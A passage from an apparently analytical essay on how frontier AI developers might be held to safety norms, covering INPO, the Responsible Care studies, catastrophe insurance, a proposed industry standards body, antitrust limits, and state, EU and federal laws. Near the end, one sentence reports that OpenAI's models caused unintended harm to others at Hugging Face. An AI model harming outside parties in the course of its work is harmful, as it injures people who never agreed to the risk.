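Rees and Trout both consider INPO unusually successful. It is hard to say how much credit it deserves, because the Commission was tightening its own rules during the same years and there was no similar group of American plants outside the institute for comparison. The industry was also easy to organize. It had few companies, and King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety had little reason to fear losing customers to one that spent less. Nobody could start a reactor without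 a licence, which kept out the kind of newcomer that breaks the norm in the heater example.

### Responsible Care without penalties

Chemical companies tried to protect their reputation with much weaker tools. During the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 its trade association introduced Responsible Care, the programme that Barnett and King later linked to smaller losses after other companies' accidents. Every member had to adopt its codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but set no targets. Each member assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled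 a member for falling short.

King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports required by federal law. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry.

The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known, as we would expect if they were protecting a reputation. They also polluted more than similar companies and improved more slowly than non-members after joining. King and Lenox ran a stricter test that compared each company with its own earlier record. The difference in that test was not statistically significant, but few companies joined or left during the period, so the result rested on few cases. The study gives no sign that joining made companies cleaner, and only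 weak evidence that it made them worse.

The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members' rate of improvement changed little. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that hadn't joined. They also warn that a code without checks can act as a "smoke screen", because a careless company that adopts it looks the same as a careful one.

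A later study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, found a different kind of benefit. It covered 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001, which had 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. The raw accident rate was higher at plants in Responsible Care, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 at other plants. But companies with dangerous plants may have been more likely to join, which would hide any improvement.

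To get around this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran looked for something that affected whether a company joined but not how often it had accidents, and used the share of certain hazardous air pollutants in the company's emissions. The law made companies reduce these pollutants anyway, so a company that emitted a lot of them gave up less by joining a programme that also called for cuts. They then estimated that members' plants had 1.32 accidents per 100 plants a year and would have had 4.31 without the programme, a reduction of 69%.

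The direction of this result is more believable than its size. It is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents. The estimated rate of 4.31 without the programme is almost four times the rate at non-members' plants, so it holds only if members' plants were far more dangerous to begin with. The same method gives a rate without the programme of 6.70 for accidents related to the programme's codes or to leaks, fires and explosions. These accidents are a subset of all accidents and can't have a higher rate, so the two estimates can't both be right.

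Still, the two studies don't contradict each other. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain that attentive managers can prevent many accidents cheaply, which saves the company money on insurance and compensation. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the law didn't restrict some of the pollutants. In separate research, they too found that the programme had not reduced pollution. Responsible Care seems to have helped where safety measures already nearly paid for themselves. Delaying a valuable AI model is more like buying new equipment, so gentle peer pressure is less likely to achieve it.

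### What certification does for careful firms

In the 2000s the association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, which made it harder for a company to adopt the codes only on paper. But these auditors check whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them, rather than measuring its accidents or emissions. The data in both studies end by 2001, so they can't show whether certification changed members' conduct.

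King and Lenox thought that self-regulation probably needed penalties from "informed outsiders". An outsider is less likely than a competitor to go easy on a friend or to punish a rival for commercial reasons, but it has to know what happens inside the company. This is difficult even in an industry as closely measured as American chemicals. INPO solved the problem by having industry experts inspect the plants, with a federal agency ready to act on what they found.

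Reliable certification would let buyers tell careful companies from careless ones, but it would also give the careful companies less reason to care what the others do. In the heater example, the four established companies together expect to lose $40 million from a fire in one of the start-up's heaters, so it would make sense for them to spend up to that much to stop it from selling. Suppose a trusted safety certificate cut each company's loss from another company's fire from $200 million to $20 million. The four would then expect to lose $4 million and would have reason to spend only a tenth as much on stopping the start-up, but the neighbors of the start-up's customers would be no safer. Waymo's attempt to separate its name from Tesla's had the same drawback.

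The certificate could help those neighbours if it gave somebody else power over the start-up. Shops might refuse to stock uncertified heaters, and if those shops would have made more than half of the start-up's sales, its gain would fall below $5 million and it would hold back. Shops have an obvious reason to refuse a dangerous product that harms their own customers, but less reason if it mainly harms strangers. In that case, the certificate has to be a condition of something the company can't do without, such as insurance, a licence or public money. NEIL's link to INPO works this way, and so will the new American rule requiring researchers with federal grants to buy DNA only from certified suppliers.

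### Insurance against an AI catastrophe

Compulsory insurance can make a company pay for the danger it creates, even if it couldn't cover the damage itself. Suppose a fire would do $1 billion of damage. The start-up can lose at most $100 million, so it ignores the rest. An insurer that covered the whole amount and expected a 5% chance of a fire each year would charge at least $50 million a year, five times what the start-up would gain by selling.

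Trout's 2025 article proposes something similar for AI. The government would require the few most advanced developers to buy insurance against particular catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or causing vital infrastructure to fail. Each policy would have to cover at least about $2 billion. Developers could not use an insurance company they own, as large corporations often do, because it would have little reason to challenge its parent.

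Insurers would probably refuse to provide this much cover. After talking to some of them, Trout expects they would charge 6% to 10% of the amount insured for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, and few would go much beyond $500 million. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. He therefore wants developers to form a mutual like NEIL, which could return any surplus to them. If developers refused, the government would make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

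Developers that owned a mutual insurer would have to pay for one another's disasters, so each would have a financial reason to object to a careless member. They could vote for its board, lend it engineers, and use it to fund safety research that no company wanted to pay for alone. The arrangement might also shield their cooperation on safety from antitrust law.

Pricing the policies would be very difficult because there has never been an AI catastrophe from which to estimate losses. Trout replies that insurers could at least charge larger-scale companies more and require specific precautions before covering anyone. His review of past disasters found that insurers priced known dangers fairly well. But the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic surprised them, and a new kind of AI failure could too.

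Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer will pay for the damage. Insurers counter this by inspecting their customers, making them pay part of each loss, and refusing claims from those who broke the terms. But some insurers reduce their costs in ways that don't make companies safer. Trout cites research on cyber insurance which found that lawyers hired by insurers helped to bury damaging information.

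Even a mutual insurer might prefer low standards. In many cases a court holds a company responsible only if it was negligent, which in practice often means less careful than is usual in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry could then lose money by raising the usual level of care, because customers who fell below it would look negligent. Trout would avoid this by making developers pay for certain kinds of harm even if they had not been careless.

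The size of the policy also limits how much an insurer would spend on prevention. If a catastrophe cost $1 trillion, an insurer with a $2 billion policy would bear at most 1/500 of the loss, far too little for it to spend what prevention was worth to the public. Trout's case for a mutual is strongest for disasters costing billions, which would frighten its members but which they could still pay for. The policies would also leave out any developer beyond the government's reach. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, though it didn't fund his research.

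### A standards body without a regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led industry body that would examine frontier models before release and could slow the whole industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which sets and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organization, but the law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, and a federal agency supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business, so members can't ignore its rules.

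Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both wanted a body that could certify compliance and limit access to systems it considered too dangerous. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

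By the end of the month, the three companies intended to go ahead without the government and hoped to start by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft presidential order failed to win enough support within the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to Gold (2026) in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

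The body would do some useful work. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* lists its planned tasks, including supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting safety incidents, and deciding who is qualified to audit a developer. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing promises, which are often vague.

Stan notes, however, that the companies had not explained what enforcement powers the body would have. It might also not cover the companies most likely to need it. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be among the first to have their models assessed, though they might be included later if their models became capable enough. Responsible Care suggests that a body without penalties can also have the opposite problem of attracting careless companies that want to look respectable. Some people in the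 industry also worry that the founders could write standards that their competitors, especially developers of open models, would struggle to meet.

Outside inspectors can't solve this by themselves. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organization, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that companies must also be required to fix the problems inspectors find, and that inspectors need a way to tell the right people when a company fails. Stan reports that, besides hiring auditors, the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment are due to adopt standards for controlling their models and arrange board reviews in January. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the agreement as "nonbinding", so a company that fails its audit has no legal duty under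 it to change anything.

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could play the role for AI that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission plays for INPO, but only if companies believed it would treat them all alike. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence. A developer might expect its treatment to depend as much on its relations with the president as on its safety record. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department gives developers some reason to think so.

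### What competitors may agree on

American antitrust law limits how far companies can go in enforcing a norm themselves, because it forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. The four heater companies may each decide separately not to sell the overnight heater, even if each is watching the others. If they promise one another not to sell it, or agree to boycott the start-up for doing so, they risk a lawsuit. A reputational norm therefore carries the least legal risk when it is weakest, because companies have promised nothing and cannot punish a breach. King and Lenox give antitrust law as one reason Responsible Care had so few penalties.

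An agreement between competitors can break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court replied that antitrust law doesn't let an industry restrict competition on the grounds that competition itself is harmful. Companies have more freedom to write technical safety standards together or share information about accidents, provided they don't use these to fix prices or exclude rivals.

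An agreement to slow down AI development is harder to defend than a shared test, because it directly delays what customers can buy. According to the Associated Press, the chatbot subscribers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026 allege that the companies' leaders made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The companies could respond that each leader may have reached the same opinion independently, and that American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for new laws. Those arguments would be weaker if the companies had privately agreed on a schedule for releasing their models.

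Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, since plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses. This is the best argument for the narrow exemption Amodei requested for safety talks, because companies might otherwise avoid discussing a dangerous flaw they all share. Rubio-Licht describes Elon Musk's suggestion that developers test one another's models before release, which would also require rivals to show each other unreleased products. In Europe, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have made the related argument that industry-developed practices, alongside government oversight, could prevent a "race to the bottom", according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026).

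The argument against an exemption is that companies meeting to discuss when a model is safe enough to release could also agree to delay products, keep prices high or adopt tests that a smaller rival can't afford. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a delay was for safety or profit. Much of the safety work may also not need an exemption, since Altman has said that companies can begin without one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

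Guidance could settle whether companies may share test results and accident reports. It would do less for a binding limit on how fast they develop AI, which needs more legal protection and is easier to abuse. The government could avoid this difficulty by setting the limit itself, because companies would then not have to agree with one another.

### What the law can enforce

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws on frontier AI, but they give officials very different powers.

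| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| **Main duties** | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | Assess and reduce large-scale risks; secure the model; report serious incidents |
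| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Power to withdraw a model** | No | No | Yes |

An American fine of $1 million is less than an hour's revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year, so the fine alone would not persuade it to delay an important model. The European Commission could fine the same company $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. That might still be less than the company would gain by releasing a model early, but the Commission can also demand that it restrict the model or take it off the market.

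California's law may have more effect through the information it produces. It protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids developers from making misleading statements about those dangers. If a court found that a developer had broken its own published framework, customers and journalists would no longer have to rely on critics' claims. The law makes reputational damage more likely, though this matters most to companies that already care about their reputation.

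Its main duties also miss some of the companies that worry least about reputation, because only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a framework. This spares small companies an expense they might not be able to afford, but it also exempts a start-up with a dangerous model and little revenue. The European rules depend mainly on how much computing power a developer used to train its model. They apply to any developer that offers a sufficiently powerful model in the EU, including Chinese companies and those that publish open models, but the Commission will find it much easier to collect a fine from a company with offices and customers in Europe.

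Three bills in the US Congress would go further. Each would create a new regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as a nuclear operator needs a licence. The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. OpenAI supported it in September, before its sponsor revised it.

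The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would place government inspectors inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Developers would be liable when their models caused unintended harm to other people, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. The regulator could also limit how quickly a company's models improved. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.
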